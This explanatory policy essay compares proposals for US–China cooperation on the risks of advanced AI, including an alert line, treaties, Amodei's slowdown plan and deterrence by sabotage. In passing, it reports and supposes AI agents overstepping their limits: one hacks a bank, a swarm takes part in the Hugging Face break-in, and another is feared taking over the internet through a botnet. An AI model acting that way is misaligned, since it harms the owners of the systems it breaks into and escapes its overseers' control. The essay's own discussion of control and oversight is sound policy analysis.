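Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank's computers. Officials in Washington think it is an ordinary malfunction, while officials in Beijing think it is the first sign of a system escaping human control. A call would still help both governments avoid retaliation and limit the damage, so both could want one without agreeing about superintelligence.

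If the two governments were instead considering a limit on training, the one that expects only malfunctions would have to keep forgoing a valuable model that it considers safe, for no benefit it can see. It would have little reason to sign, and if it did sign, it would have a strong incentive to cheat. Its worried rival can foresee this, so it too has little reason to stop, as in the worked model.

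Better verification would not persuade an unworried government to sign, because inspectors can catch cheating but can't give that government a reason to join. Money could provide a reason, as it did for countries that joined the Montreal Protocol late, and so could threats or some other fear. Without one of these, a limit on development requires both governments to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, while the alert line does not require that shared belief.

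### Keeping the lead while slowing down

Chris McGuire doubts that the United States and China can agree on much more than they did in September as long as China hopes to catch up, and the record of the talks supports him. But what they can agree on can change, as it did within weeks when Mythos alarmed the White House. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

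Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development without depending on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

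Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control powerful ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
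2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The American lead would make the slowdown possible, because the United States could give up part of that lead to work on safety and still be ahead.

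The plan's main advantage is that its first two steps need nothing from China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take them, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that computing power lets the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in international negotiations.

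Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the United States' lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so it would probably need an international agreement.

Lifland was replying to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. In it, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is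 serious, and then to negotiate. No government has yet made such a sacrifice to show that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

China's likely response is the other weakness of Amodei's plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down until its rival has caught up. Amodei wants the leader to hold its rival back while it slows down, so Beijing would help preserve its own disadvantage by cooperating.

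Amodei's language may also make negotiation with China less likely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger." For readers who take loss of control seriously, Bauschard (2026) asked a harder question in *The Race to What?*: why should anyone assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make its lead decisive?

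Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In his second essay, Amodei asked for laws that require evaluators and let the government block dangerous models. Such laws would largely meet Karpf's objection if Congress passed them.

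The third step would still need much of what MIRI's treaty needs. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

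Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect restraint without any agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when their paper on the idea came out in 2025. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction. According to Lawfare's summary, great powers would sabotage each other's AI projects rather than risk being dominated or seeing a rival lose control of its AI. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and, at the extreme, end with strikes on data centers. Each government would expect this and so would not rush to build superintelligence.

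This idea is attractive because governments would not have to believe that superintelligence could escape human control. A government that thought loss of control was science fiction would still not want its rival to dominate it. The plan also would not depend on anyone keeping a promise, and governments would use spies rather than inspectors to monitor one another.

Nobody knows when to strike, because a training run that leads to superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, may be hard to recognize. It may look much like the run before it. A government could attack an ordinary project and start a war, or wait until it was too late. The threat of attack would also encourage each side to hide its data centers or put them underground, so spies would learn less and a later treaty would be harder to verify.

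Sabotaging a rival's project also does nothing to restrain a government's own laboratories. If each government thought only its own system was safe, it could attack the rival's project and continue with its own. The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors would require that rival to be able to strike back just as effectively.

Deterrence and a treaty partly overlap. Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of disruption against anyone who keeps building superintelligence, but their coalition would first agree on what was forbidden, so a government would know which conduct would bring an attack.

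### What each proposal asks of governments

The levels in the table are estimates of the minimum acceptance needed, assuming no other fear or reward takes its place.

| Proposal | Acceptance of loss of control needed | From whom | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on development (MIRI) | Level 4 | US and China, then every country that could build superintelligence | Chip counts, inspectors in data centers, interviews with researchers |
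| Red lines | Level 3 | US and China at least | Tests that models cannot fool |
| Alert line (Liu, Triolo) | None | US and China | Test messages and some way to check a caller's account |
| Shared tests for loss of control (Liu) | Level 1 | US and China | Each side repeats the tests on its own models |
| Nothing beyond present results (McGuire) | None | – | None beyond the alert line |
| Slowing down at home (Amodei's first two steps) | Level 3, if required by law | US and other democracies | Evaluators inside companies |
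| Global coordination (Amodei's third step) | Level 3 or 4 | Democracies and China | Proof that rivals have slowed down too |
| Threat of sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | None; fear of the rival is enough | Great powers | Spying on rival projects |

China's statements have reached level 2, and the Trump administration's have reached level 1 at most. The alert line and the shared tests are therefore the only new forms of cooperation in the table for which both governments already acknowledge enough danger.

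### How governments have replied

No government is known to have replied publicly to MIRI's draft, or to have adopted the red lines that public figures asked for by the end of 2026. The closest thing to an American answer came on September 14, when Trump said that efforts to make his administration slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KNBA reported. Nine days later, at the Security Council, Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control", which would presumably include a treaty. Both men were responding to much milder ideas than MIRI's.

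Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering but has not ruled out a treaty. The state-run China Daily attacked his plan in an editorial that also called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone," according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Bishop makes almost the same argument for narrow steps. The newspaper suggested starting with the planned dialogue between the two governments.
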